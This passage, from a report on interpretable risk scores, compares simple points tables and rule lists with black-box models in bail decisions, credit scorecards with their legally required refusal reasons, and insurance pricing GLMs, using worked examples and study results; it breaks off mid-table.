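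Angelino and colleagues compared COMPAS with the rule lists that CORELS found, which use only age, sex and the number of prior offences. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. The lists correctly predicted the outcome in 66.5 percent of test cases and COMPAS in 66.0 percent, a difference well within the variation between test sets.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) fitted a linear model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. The model was 67 percent accurate, according to GCN (2018). Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that these participants were 62 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS in the same study.

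Matching COMPAS is weak evidence for short models, because COMPAS may itself be a simple sum of weighted factors, as attempts to reconstruct it suggest (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026, in *Man and Machine*). Stronger evidence comes from Angelino and colleagues' test, in which random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines did no better than the rule lists. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, also finds that logistic regression and random forests perform similarly in predicting reoffending. Courts record only a few facts about each defendant, and much of what decides whether he will be arrested again hasn't happened yet.

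The rule lists and the two-input model have been published, but no court is known to use them. Complex models are rare in courts too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine learning system in use for assessing such risks, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### The Public Safety Assessment

American courts do use a published points table, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), when they decide whether to release people before trial. Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains that researchers developed it from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions. Its points appear to be rounded results of a logistic regression, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. It scores the risk of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest separately. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from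 the organisation that promotes the tool, prints all three tables. This is the one for a new arrest:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
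| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A second table turns the total into a grade from 1 to 6. For example, a 21-year-old man arrested for theft might get 2 points for his age, 3 for another pending charge, 1 for a misdemeanor conviction and 1 for missing a court date last year. His total is 7, which is grade 5. If he were 23, his total would be 5 and his grade 4. A local chart then matches the grades to conditions of release, such as regular check-ins, and the judge decides.

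The arithmetic is easy, but courts are no longer allowed to do it by hand. Angelino and colleagues mention a lawsuit over PSA scores that officials had miscalculated in serious cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires software to add up the points and forbids local changes to them. It also requires each report to show the person's result on all nine factors, so a defence lawyer can check the inputs and repeat the addition.

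The PSA's promoters cite validation studies in four states, which found that people with higher scores tended to have worse outcomes. This is a weak standard, since a tool can meet it and still be poor at distinguishing people who will have bad outcomes from those who won't. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA.

The best evidence on the PSA's effects is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Court officials saw the scores and a recommendation in a random half of first hearings. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions moved moderately towards the recommendations. Among people with a grade of 5 for new arrests, like the man in the example, 45 percent were released without cash bail when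 officials saw the PSA, and 58 percent when they did not. Outcomes hardly changed. New crimes followed in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. People with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the scores did little to predict who would miss court. The researchers also estimate that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested, in which case even a perfect score could have changed little.

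*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the same trial and found that the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would have led to significantly more errors about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, mainly because the PSA recommended requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in 30 percent of cases where the judge had not seen them and in about 25 percent where the judge had.

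Places that adopted the PSA as part of a wider reform have better results. Smith (2019), in *Study*, reports that courts in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more people with no significant increase in missed court dates or new charges. MDRC's *Study Finds New Jersey's Pretrial Reform Shows Early Signs* reports that New Jersey had fewer arrests for minor charges and shorter stays in jail. Both places changed their bail policies when they adopted the PSA, so these results don't show what the score contributed.

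### How these scores fail

Scores can become inaccurate as medical practice changes. EuroSCORE, a European points table for the risk of dying after heart surgery, was based on data from 1995. When its developers checked it on patients from 2010, it predicted that 5.8 percent would die, but only 3.9 percent did, because surgery had become safer. It still ranked patients fairly well, so the problem would not have shown up in the AUC alone. Hospitals need to compare predicted risks with actual outcomes every year or so.

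Using a score can also distort the data later used to check it. *Effects of Epileptiform Activity on Discharge Outcome in Critically Ill Patients* (2022) notes that seizure scores such as 2HELPS2B often ignore treatment. If doctors begin giving drugs to everyone with 2 points, fewer of those patients will have seizures and the stated 27 percent risk will be too high. If they stop recording after an hour for everyone with 0 points, they will find fewer seizures in that group and the score will look better than it is.

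Rounding a score's points can make its risk estimates less accurate. One common shortcut gives every chosen input a single point. When Ustun and Rudin tried it on the seizure data, the AUC was an acceptable 0.759, but the calibration error was 24.6 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for their optimised four-item table. 2HELPS2B has the same problem to a lesser degree. Each extra point multiplies the predicted odds of a seizure by about 2.7, regardless of the data. At a total of 2, the predicted risk is 27 percent, but 34 percent of patients with that total had seizures in both groups. Printing the observed share beside each total would correct this. The PSA loses information when it converts points to grades, because someone with 9 points and someone with 13 both get a 6.

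**Equal accuracy leaves group differences in place.** ProPublica found that black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk by COMPAS. The rule lists that match its accuracy have much the same gap. An invented example shows how this can happen when a score is equally accurate for both groups and a rating means the same in each:

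| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 600, of whom 420 are arrested again | 300, of whom 210 are arrested again |
| Rated low risk | 400, of whom 120 are arrested again | 700, of whom 210 are arrested again |
| Correct predictions | 70% | 70% |
| Rated high risk among those not arrested again | 180 of 460 (39%) | 90 of 580 (16%) |

More people in group A have the attributes that lead to a high rating, so more of its harmless members get one too. In the Broward records, black defendants were younger on average than white defendants and had more past crimes, with an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6. Angelino and colleagues included race in the input data for CORELS, but none of the optimal lists used it, so deleting race from the data would not have changed them. But anyone can read the list and see that it predicts arrest for people with more than three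 prior offences, count how many people in each group meet that condition, and ask how far those counts reflect where police make arrests.

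## Credit: scorecards and reasons for refusal

Consumer lending is probably the largest field that routinely uses learned points tables. Lenders derive a scorecard's points from the repayment records of past borrowers, whereas many hospital scores started from doctors' judgement. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces the statistical approach to 1941, when the economist David Durand applied it to instalment loans. Logistic regression became the industry's standard method by the 1990s and remains so in regulated consumer lending.

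### Building a scorecard

An invented lender has records of 10,000 finished loans. Borrowers repaid 9,000 of them and defaulted on 1,000. An analyst turns these records into a scorecard in four steps:

1. Sort each characteristic into a few categories, called bins.
2. Give each bin a weight of evidence (WoE), which is ln(share of all repayers in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin). Borrowers who owe over 60 percent of their card limit make up 20 percent of repayers and 50 percent of defaulters, so their WoE is ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92.
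3. Fit a logistic regression: ln(odds of repayment) = α + β₁·WoE₁ + β₂·WoE₂ + β₃·WoE₃. The weights β usually come out below 1 because the characteristics overlap. People with heavy card debt have often missed payments too, and the regression avoids counting the same trouble twice. Here α is 2.2 and the three weights are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6.
4. Convert the result into points.

The fourth step needs two choices. The software company Datrics gives a common pair in Datrics' *Scorecard*: 600 points mean odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 points double the odds. An R function called *scale_double_odds* has the same values as its defaults. They fix the two constants in score = offset + factor × ln(odds):

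factor = 20 / ln 2 = 28.85

offset = 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.1.

The analyst divides the offset and α equally among the three characteristics, so each bin gets

(487.1 + 28.85 × 2.2) / 3 + 28.85 × β × WoE

points. The first part is 183.5 for every bin.

| Characteristic | Bin | Repayers | Defaulters | WoE | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt as a share of the limit | under 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.92 | 205 |
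| | 30 to 60% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 184 |
| | over 60% | 20% | 50% | −0.92 | 162 |
| Last missed payment | never | 70% | 35% | 0.69 | 202 |
| | over a year ago | 20% | 25% | −0.22 | 178 |
| | within a year | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | 148 |
| Average age of accounts | over 8 years | 40% | 20% | 0.69 | 196 |
| | 3 to 8 years | 40% | 40% | 0 | 184 |
| | under 3 years | 20% | 40% | −0.69 | 172 |

An applicant owes 70 percent of her card limit, last missed a payment three years ago, and has accounts that average two years old. She gets 162 + 178 + 172 = 512 points. Her log odds of repaying are (512 − 487.1) / 28.85 = 0.86, which means odds of about 2.4 to 1 and a 30 percent risk of default. If a default costs the lender ten times as much as a lost customer, it should require odds of at least 10 to 1. The pass mark is then 554, so the lender refuses her.

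Bins make scores jump at their edges. An applicant whose card debt rises from 59 to 61 percent of her limit loses 22 points, enough to halve her stated odds of repaying, though her real risk has hardly changed. Narrower bins make the jumps smaller but leave fewer past borrowers in each bin from which to estimate its points.

A three-digit credit score can come from a model that has no points table. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes how to use a fitted cubic curve to convert the output of any machine learning model to the range and odds of an existing score. A regulator therefore has to ask for the model itself to find out what kind a lender uses.

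### From points to reasons

An American lender that refuses credit to a consumer must state its specific reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd.

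The commentary accepts two ways of picking reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. With invented averages, the refused applicant's results would be:

| | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
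|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | 162 | 181 | 19 | 189 | 27 |
| Last missed payment | 178 | 192 | 14 | 190 | 12 |
| Age of accounts | 172 | 185 | 13 | 186 | 14 |

Card debt is the first reason for refusal under either method, but the second reason depends on which method the lender uses. So even with a scorecard, the lender has some choice about which reasons to give, though anyone with the table and the averages can check the result.

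The law requires less explanation than a scorecard can provide. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to say what would have changed the decision. With a scorecard, a lender can work out in seconds that this applicant would have passed with card debt below 30 percent of her limit, because the extra 43 points would have brought her score to 555.

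### Policy rules around the score

Most lenders also apply policy rules, such as a minimum age, a ban on recently bankrupt applicants, or a limit on the share of income that goes to debt payments. These look much more like if-then rules than the scorecard does, but they are not learned. Managers write them based on the law, experience and how much risk the lender will accept.

The distinction also determines which reasons the refusal notice must give. The CFPB requires a lender that refuses someone under an automatic-denial rule to name the factor that triggered the rule, so if an applicant with 590 points is refused for a recent bankruptcy, the lender must cite the bankruptcy. If her score is too low instead, the reasons must come from the scorecard. Some lenders send borderline scores to a loan officer, and if the officer refuses, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's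 review.

### Reasons from a black box

A black-box model doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender needs a separate method, such as SHAP, to do so. SHAP averages each input's effect over the different orders in which the inputs can be added, and this average can mislead an applicant when inputs interact.

A model might score an applicant with low card debt and a long credit history at 600. High debt alone would lower the score to 590, a short history alone would lower it to 595, and the two together would lower it to 555. High debt therefore removes 10 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second. SHAP averages these and attributes 25 of the 45 lost points to high debt and, by the same calculation, 20 to the short history. But an applicant with both problems who paid off her debt would regain 40 points, not 25. In a scorecard, the points attributed to a problem always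 equal the points an applicant would regain by fixing it, so the reasons for a refusal can also serve as advice.

Highly correlated inputs cause another problem. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, note that SHAP sometimes assigns a positive effect to one such input and a negative effect to the other, or splits the effect between them. A notice might then give one measure of debt as a reason for refusal while a nearly identical measure counted in the applicant's favour. The choice of comparison group also affects the reasons given, as it does for a scorecard and did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

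The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two scorecard methods. That test is clear for a model that assigns points to each factor, but for a black box with strong interactions between factors, it is hard to say what the results should be similar to.

### The US rule in December 2026

Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on complex models. In a 2022 circular, it had told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. A second circular, CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), covered the checklist of sample reasons printed in the regulation. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes its short answer that lenders could not rely on the checklist when the sample reasons did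 not accurately describe why they had refused someone.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", said it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that other federal agencies and the states share much of its authority. The circulars interpreted existing law, so the statute, the regulation and the commentary remain in force. A lender that sends vague reasons still breaks the rule, but the CFPB is less likely to enforce it.

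A larger revision of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. It ended liability under the regulation for neutral practices that harm one group more than others, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the changes, lists refusal notices among the parts that did not change. Two lawsuits seek to overturn the revision, but neither concerns the notices. One is in Washington, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two community organisations filed the other in Massachusetts on 29 October.

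Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Listing the data is easier than explaining how a model combined them, so a bank using a black-box model could comply.

### What lenders use

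Surveys of European banks show AI spreading in credit scoring, but they give different figures for how many banks use it. Schwartz and colleagues cite a European Banking Authority report from November 2024 in which 54 percent of banks used AI to score credit or assess borrowers. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. Those ten were about two thirds of the large banks that had reported such uses, which suggests a total of about 15 among the more than 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. The two surveys probably counted different things, since a bank can say it uses AI in credit scoring when a model only prepares data or scores one small product. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong increase in use between 2023 and 2024.

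Banks have been slower to change the models that set their capital, the money they must hold against losses. In a consultation that closed before August 2023, the French banking federation (FBF) told the European Banking Authority that its members used no sophisticated machine learning for this purpose. FBF's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* gives two reasons: such models are hard to interpret, and it was unclear whether supervisors would accept them. One member was considering a random forest for a part of the calculation where logistic regression and decision trees had done badly.

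Cometa's *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives* contrasts banks that use logistic regression and scorecards with newer online financial technology firms that use tree ensembles and neural networks and explain them afterwards. It describes a general pattern and doesn't report how many lenders use each kind of model.

### The gap on real loans

In studies of real loans, the gap in AUC between logistic regression and black boxes ranges from almost nothing to about five points. Lenders often report how well a model ranks borrowers as a Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so a gap of one point in AUC is a gap of two points in Gini.

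| Study | Data | Logistic regression | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | LendingClub personal loans | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| Fuster and colleagues (2022) | over 9 million US mortgages | about 0.85 | about 0.86 |
| Lessmann and colleagues (2015) | eight credit data sets, 41 methods | baseline | 0.03 to 0.05 higher |

Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018, as a lender would have to. About a fifth of the borrowers defaulted. The black box was XGBoost, which they hardly tuned, so 0.4 points is probably an underestimate of its advantage. The figures for Lessmann and colleagues are the ones *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* reports for ensembles. None of the three studies includes the tabular foundation models that now lead the general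 benchmarks.

Some of the logistic regressions in these studies are also not scorecards. The LendingClub model had 87 inputs, perhaps ten times as many as a table that a loan officer could read. But a good scorecard's bins can capture curved relationships that a plain regression misses.

Small gaps in AUC can still affect who gets credit. Fuster and colleagues estimated that switching from logistic regression to a random forest would let slightly more people get a mortgage, but would widen the differences in interest rates between racial groups. Alonso and Carbó (2021) compared XGBoost with a penalised logistic regression on consumer loans from a Spanish bank, and estimated that XGBoost could lower the bank's capital requirement by 12.4 to 17 percent. Much of the reduction comes from the capital formula, under which required capital rises steeply at low risks and then flattens. A model that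 separates good and bad borrowers more sharply therefore tends to lower total required capital, even when the borrowers' actual risk and the average predicted risk stay the same.

All these studies have outcome data only for people who got a loan, so they can't show how either kind of model would have performed on the applicants whom lenders refused.

### How typical is the FICO challenge?

The best-known evidence that small models can match black boxes in credit comes from the FICO home equity data, on which IBM's two rules and a single optimised tree both came within about two points of more complex models. The data favour small models in several ways:

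- There are only about 10,000 records, too few for a black box to learn many fine distinctions.
- Specialists had already condensed each applicant's credit history into 23 inputs, one of which is itself a risk score. Much of the pattern-finding was over before the competition began.
- About half the borrowers fell behind. Where only 2 percent do, a yes-or-no rule that is right about most people can simply approve everyone, and the lender needs well-calibrated probabilities instead.
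- The records have no dates, so nobody can test a model on later applicants.

The challenge is fair evidence about lenders that buy ready-made summaries from a credit bureau (a company that collects payment records), but poor evidence about lenders that work from raw bank transactions.

### Closing the gap with readable models

Penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR), which Dumitrescu and colleagues published in 2022, lets a scorecard use combinations of inputs. It grows small trees with one or two splits, turns their branches into yes-or-no conditions such as "history of at least three years and card debt over 60 percent", and weights each condition with a logistic regression. A penalty removes most of the conditions. If few enough remain, the result is a points table in which some rows combine inputs.

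Schwartz and colleagues tested PLTR on the LendingClub loans, where it did worse than XGBoost. The additive model EBM did better than both, with an AUC of 0.674 when it had all the inputs. They then used SHAP to rank the black box's inputs and retrained the EBM on the top few. Using more than ten inputs hardly improved accuracy.

When the EBM could combine pairs of inputs, one learned pair implied that high earners with small loans were more likely to default than low earners with large ones, although the separate curves for income and loan size both made sense. Allowing up to nine pairs raised the F1 score, which balances missed defaults against false alarms, by at most 0.4 percent, so a lender could leave them out. A ten-input EBM without pairs is close to a scorecard, and cutting each curve into four or five steps would make it one. How much that would reduce accuracy on these loans is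 unknown, but it would be easy to test.

Two methods learn the points directly. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) uses boosting, as XGBoost does, but produces a table of points that a person can add up. In tests that were not specific to credit, it lost little accuracy in many cases compared with black-box boosting. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) searches for a table that maximizes net benefit. For a lender, net benefit is the number of defaulters refused minus w times the number of good borrowers refused, where w is the cost of losing a good borrower divided by the cost of a default. If w is 0.1, a table that refuses two more defaulters and 12 more good borrowers per 1,000 applicants raises net benefit by 2 − (0.1 × 12) = 0.8 of a default, even though it makes ten more errors. The search therefore assigns the table's few whole-number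 points where they affect the lender's decisions.

### Where the gap widens

A scorecard can't use bank transactions directly. One customer may have thousands of payments a year, and somebody first has to reduce them to named facts, such as the number of months in which the account ran empty. A black-box model can use many more of these summaries or learn its own. Gambacorta and colleagues (2019) found that machine learning with transaction data from a Chinese lender predicted losses better than traditional models after a sudden tightening of credit. The advantage was smaller for borrowers with longer credit histories.

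People with thin files, meaning little or no record of past borrowing, therefore have the most to gain from a change. But better data may help them more than a more complex model would. Berg and colleagues (2020) looked at about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay later. Ten simple facts, such as the type of device and the email provider, predicted default with an AUC of 0.696, against 0.683 for the credit bureau's score. Combining the facts with the score raised the AUC to 0.736. The model was a logistic regression, so a scorecard could have captured much of the gain. New inputs also carry a risk, since the type of phone someone owns can reveal income or age. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that even rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026)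 reports.

The LendingClub loans show that a large number of inputs is not enough to widen the gap. Whether someone has already refined the inputs matters more. Moscatelli and colleagues (2019), at the Bank of Italy, predicted defaults by Italian companies. Machine learning did much better than logistic regression when the models had only the companies' accounts. Its lead shrank when the models also had the national credit register's records of how each company had handled its debts, and it almost disappeared when the sample was small.

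## Insurance: pricing tables filed with regulators

Most car and home insurers learn their prices from past claims in the form of a table, and in most countries the law makes them document it for a regulator. The table has a base premium and one factor for each attribute of the customer, and the price is the product. Suppose the base premium is $400, and the factors are 1.3 for drivers under 25, 0.9 for a small engine and 1.1 for a city address. A young city driver with a small car pays

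400 × 1.3 × 0.9 × 1.1 = $514.80.

She can work out that the same policy will cost $396 once she turns 25. Such a table is symbolic in the broad sense.

### Learning the factors from claims

Insurers usually learn the factors with a generalized linear model (GLM), a family of methods that includes the logistic regression behind scorecards. They fit one GLM to the number of claims per year (frequency) and another to the average cost of a claim (severity). Multiplying the two predictions gives the expected cost of a policy. The frequency model is

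ln(expected claims) = ln(years insured) + β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where each x is 1 if the customer has an attribute and 0 otherwise. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so e^β₀ is the base rate and e^β₁ is the factor for the first attribute. The fitting procedure picks the βs that make the predicted claims add up to the actual claims in every category.

An invented portfolio shows why this is better than looking at one attribute at a time, which Kuo and Lupton (2020), in *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, describe as the traditional method:

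| | Country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Older drivers | 300 claims in 6,000 years | 150 claims in 2,000 years |
| Young drivers | 50 claims in 500 years | 225 claims in 1,500 years |

Overall, young drivers have 2.44 times as many claims per year as older ones, and city drivers have 1.99 times as many as country drivers. Young city drivers have three times as many claims as older country drivers, but multiplying these ratios gives 4.9. The product is too high because most of the young drivers live in the city, so each ratio includes part of the other's effect. Fitting a GLM gives factors of 2 for youth and 1.5 for the city, which match all four cells exactly.

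*Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues, 2019) contains a complete model for a Belgian car insurer, with 45 numbers for claim frequency and 27 for claim severity. The base rate is 0.112 claims a year. For a 20-year-old with a diesel car in the riskiest group of postcodes, the expected number of claims a year is 0.112 × 1.38 × 1.20 × 1.43 = 0.265, apart from a small correction for the combination of age and engine power. The average claim for a driver of that age with an eight-year-old car and basic cover is about €1,700, so the policy should cost the insurer about €450 a year in claims.

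### What a state reviewer checks

In the United States, each state regulates insurance separately. Insurers submit their rates and rules through a shared electronic system called SERFF, and the state decides whether the filings comply with its law. The main legal test is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which the state regulators run jointly, publishes guidance for these reviews. One of its committees adopted a paper on predictive models in December 2020, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Kuo and Lupton list some of the checks from an earlier draft of that paper. Each input should have an intuitive or demonstrable relationship to expected losses. The reviewer should also find out how much the new model would change existing customers' premiums, and how the insurer would explain the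 change to customers who ask.

The paper was written mainly for GLMs, so NAIC added *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) for random forests and boosted trees. The appendix sorts the information a reviewer might need into four levels. Level 1 includes the data sources, the treatment of missing values and the reasons for choosing this type of model. Reviewers ask for level 4 information, such as a check of the insurer's data against outside reports, only if they have serious concerns. The appendix also covers technical differences from GLMs. For example, if an insurer sorted ages into bins before growing the trees, a reviewer should ask why, because trees choose their own cut-offs.

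NAIC also has staff who review models when a state asks. According to a draft manual for this service (NAIC, 2025), the staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and do not test whether its factors correlate with characteristics that insurers may not use. They leave those judgments to the states. The manual's checklist of documents that a state must collect covered only GLMs, and checklists for other models were to be added later. NAIC (2024) lists an appendix for additive models, adopted in spring 2023, and a planned one for some other kinds of regression.

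### A requirement in practice?

Filing rules favour readable tables but do not require them. Henckaerts and colleagues note that an insurer could file a boosted model by printing every tree, but the regulator would learn little from the printout. Their own boosted model, trained on the same records as the 45-number table, had 1,400 trees for frequency alone. In a 2017 NAIC survey cited by Kuo and Lupton, regulators most often named complex filings or a lack of resources and expertise as a key obstacle to reviewing models. An insurer that files a black box can therefore expect more questions and a longer wait.

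Some insurers file models other than generalized linear models (GLMs). *Random Forest Models* (Kloese, 2021), a presentation by an NAIC actuary, calls GLMs the industry standard but says the review team had already seen additive models, tree ensembles and neural networks, the last mostly for scoring images. *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (Chevalier and Côté, 2024) reports that actuaries increasingly use boosted trees because they predict better than GLMs. Côté has seen many Canadian insurers prefer boosted trees to other machine learning methods for predicting claims, according to The Actuary's *Prize-Winning Paper Tackles Machine Learning Actuarial Models*.

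Regulation may be only part of the reason GLMs are so common, since many of the people who set prices learned GLMs first. Kuo and Lupton report that American actuaries' professional exams gave GLMs serious attention from 2006 and added several machine learning methods only in 2018.

A filed table can also be less readable than it looks. One of its inputs may be a score from another model, such as a credit score, and that model may be a black box. The NAIC tells reviewers to examine such a model in the same way as the main one. Insurers can often keep parts of a filing confidential, so customers may not be able to see a table that the regulator can read. Kuo and Lupton show with an example that a GLM with dozens of inputs and combinations of inputs can be as hard to follow as a black box.

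### Four models on one Belgian portfolio

Henckaerts and colleagues compared a GLM with a single tree, a random forest and boosted trees on 163,212 Belgian policyholders from 1997. They divided the policyholders into six parts and tested each model on every part after training it on the other five.

They scored the frequency predictions by deviance, for which lower is better. A customer with y claims and a prediction of f contributes

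2 × [y × ln(y/f) − (y − f)],

and the deviance is the average over all customers. With a prediction of 0.1, a customer without a claim contributes 0.2 and a customer with one claim contributes 2.8.

Boosted trees had the lowest deviance on all six parts, followed by the GLM, the random forest and the single tree. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts, 2025) gives the figures for boosted trees, which average 0.530, and for the GLM, which average 0.532. The difference is only 0.4 percent, but most of the deviance comes from chance, which no model can remove. If every driver had a true rate of 0.1 and the model predicted exactly that, the deviance would still be about 0.47. For severity, no method was clearly best.

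To express the difference in money, Henckaerts and colleagues imagined an insurer that charges premiums from one model and uses a second to find customers it is overcharging or undercharging. The insurer sorts its policies by the ratio of the second premium to the first and keeps only those below some cut-off. The table gives the average profit over all possible cut-offs:

| Model behind the premiums | Most useful second model | Average profit |
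|---|---|---|
| GLM | Boosted trees | 3.3% |
| Random forest | Boosted trees | 3.8% |
| Single tree | Boosted trees | 6.0% |
| Boosted trees | GLM | 2.0% |

The 3.3 percent figure assumes that an insurer can drop whichever customers it likes, so it is not a forecast, but it does show that a 0.4 percent gap in deviance can matter commercially. The last row shows that the GLM also contains information that the boosted trees lack. The single tree did worst, so a law that required rules in the strict sense would have forced this insurer to replace its pricing table with a less accurate model.

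For half the customers, the two models' premiums differed by no more than 12 percent. Customers aged about 75 would have paid 30 percent less on average under the boosted trees.

### Turning a black box into a table

An insurer that can't file its best model can still use it to build a better table. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, automate this in five steps:

1. Train a black box on the claims.
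2. Calculate the black box's average prediction for each value of each attribute. For age 20, this means setting every customer's age to 20, leaving everything else as it is, and averaging the predictions.
3. Merge values with similar averages into bins. Only neighbouring ages can share a bin, but any two makes of car can.
4. Look for pairs of attributes whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and sort those differences into bins too.
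5. Fit a GLM to the actual claims, using the bins as its attributes.

In step 3, the program chooses the bins for each attribute that minimise

average of (value's prediction − bin's prediction)² + λ × log₁₀(number of bins),

where common values count for more in the average. Suppose there are four equally common engine sizes, with average predictions of 0.10, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.16 claims a year. The best score for each number of bins, in millionths, would be:

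| Bins | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 650 | **650** |
| 2 | 28 | **55** | 3,035 |
| 3 | 17 | 60 | 4,784 |
| 4 | **6** | 60 | 6,021 |

The lowest λ keeps all four engine sizes separate, the middle one separates small engines from large ones, and the highest puts them all in one bin, which removes engine size from the table. The program tries many values of λ and keeps the one whose table best predicts claims in cross-validation. In one portfolio, the program merged 41 makes of car into 11 groups.

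The finished tables can be very short. The one for a Norwegian portfolio has 12 numbers. An older man with no limit on his yearly driving has a base rate of 0.09 claims. A limit of 12,000 kilometres multiplies this by 0.54, and living in the riskiest region multiplies it by 1.26. If both apply, the rate is also multiplied by 0.92, because their combined effect is smaller than the product of the two factors.

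On six motor portfolios, the tables' deviance was 0.03 to 1.80 percent higher than the boosted trees', with an average of 0.64 percent. Among models trained to imitate the boosted trees' predictions, a small tree was 1.97 percent worse on average and a linear model 4.79 percent worse. Learning rules directly can work better than simplifying a black box, and this method does some of each, because its factors come from real claims. Henckaerts and colleagues describe no separate test set for these figures, so the gap in accuracy could be larger on new customers.

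### Results in Australia, Belgium and France

Holvoet and colleagues did use separate test customers, in a benchmark that first appeared in 2023. Their black box was a set of boosted trees with a neural network that corrected its predictions. They compared it with an ordinary GLM and with a table built from the black box by a similar method. These are the deviances for claim frequency:

| | Ordinary GLM | Table from the black box | Black box | Share of the gap closed |
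|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.3817 | 0.3805 | 0.3782 | 34% |
| Belgium | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | 0.5279 | 17% |
| France | 0.2761 | 0.2738 | 0.2695 | 35% |

The new table predicted claim frequency better than the ordinary GLM in all three countries, but only the French improvement was statistically significant. For severity, it had a lower deviance than the ordinary GLM only in Australia. When frequency and severity were combined into full premiums, the new tables separated good and bad risks better in Belgium and France, while the ordinary GLM separated them better in Australia. Holvoet and colleagues built no new table for a fourth portfolio, from Norway, which had only four attributes. The ordinary GLM already predicted frequency there as well as the black box did.

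The improved French table was harder to read than the ordinary GLM. It used eight attributes and nine combinations of attributes, such as the make of car with the region, while the GLM used six attributes and no combinations. An insurer could still print the new table, but a customer would have trouble finding out why her premium was high.

None of these comparisons includes tabular foundation models, but three of the four portfolios are above the size at which those models fell behind in *Beyond IID*'s tests.

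### What the conversion loses

The largest differences affect unusual customers. Holvoet and colleagues compared predictions for three French profiles:

| | Table from the black box | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.020 | 0.021 |
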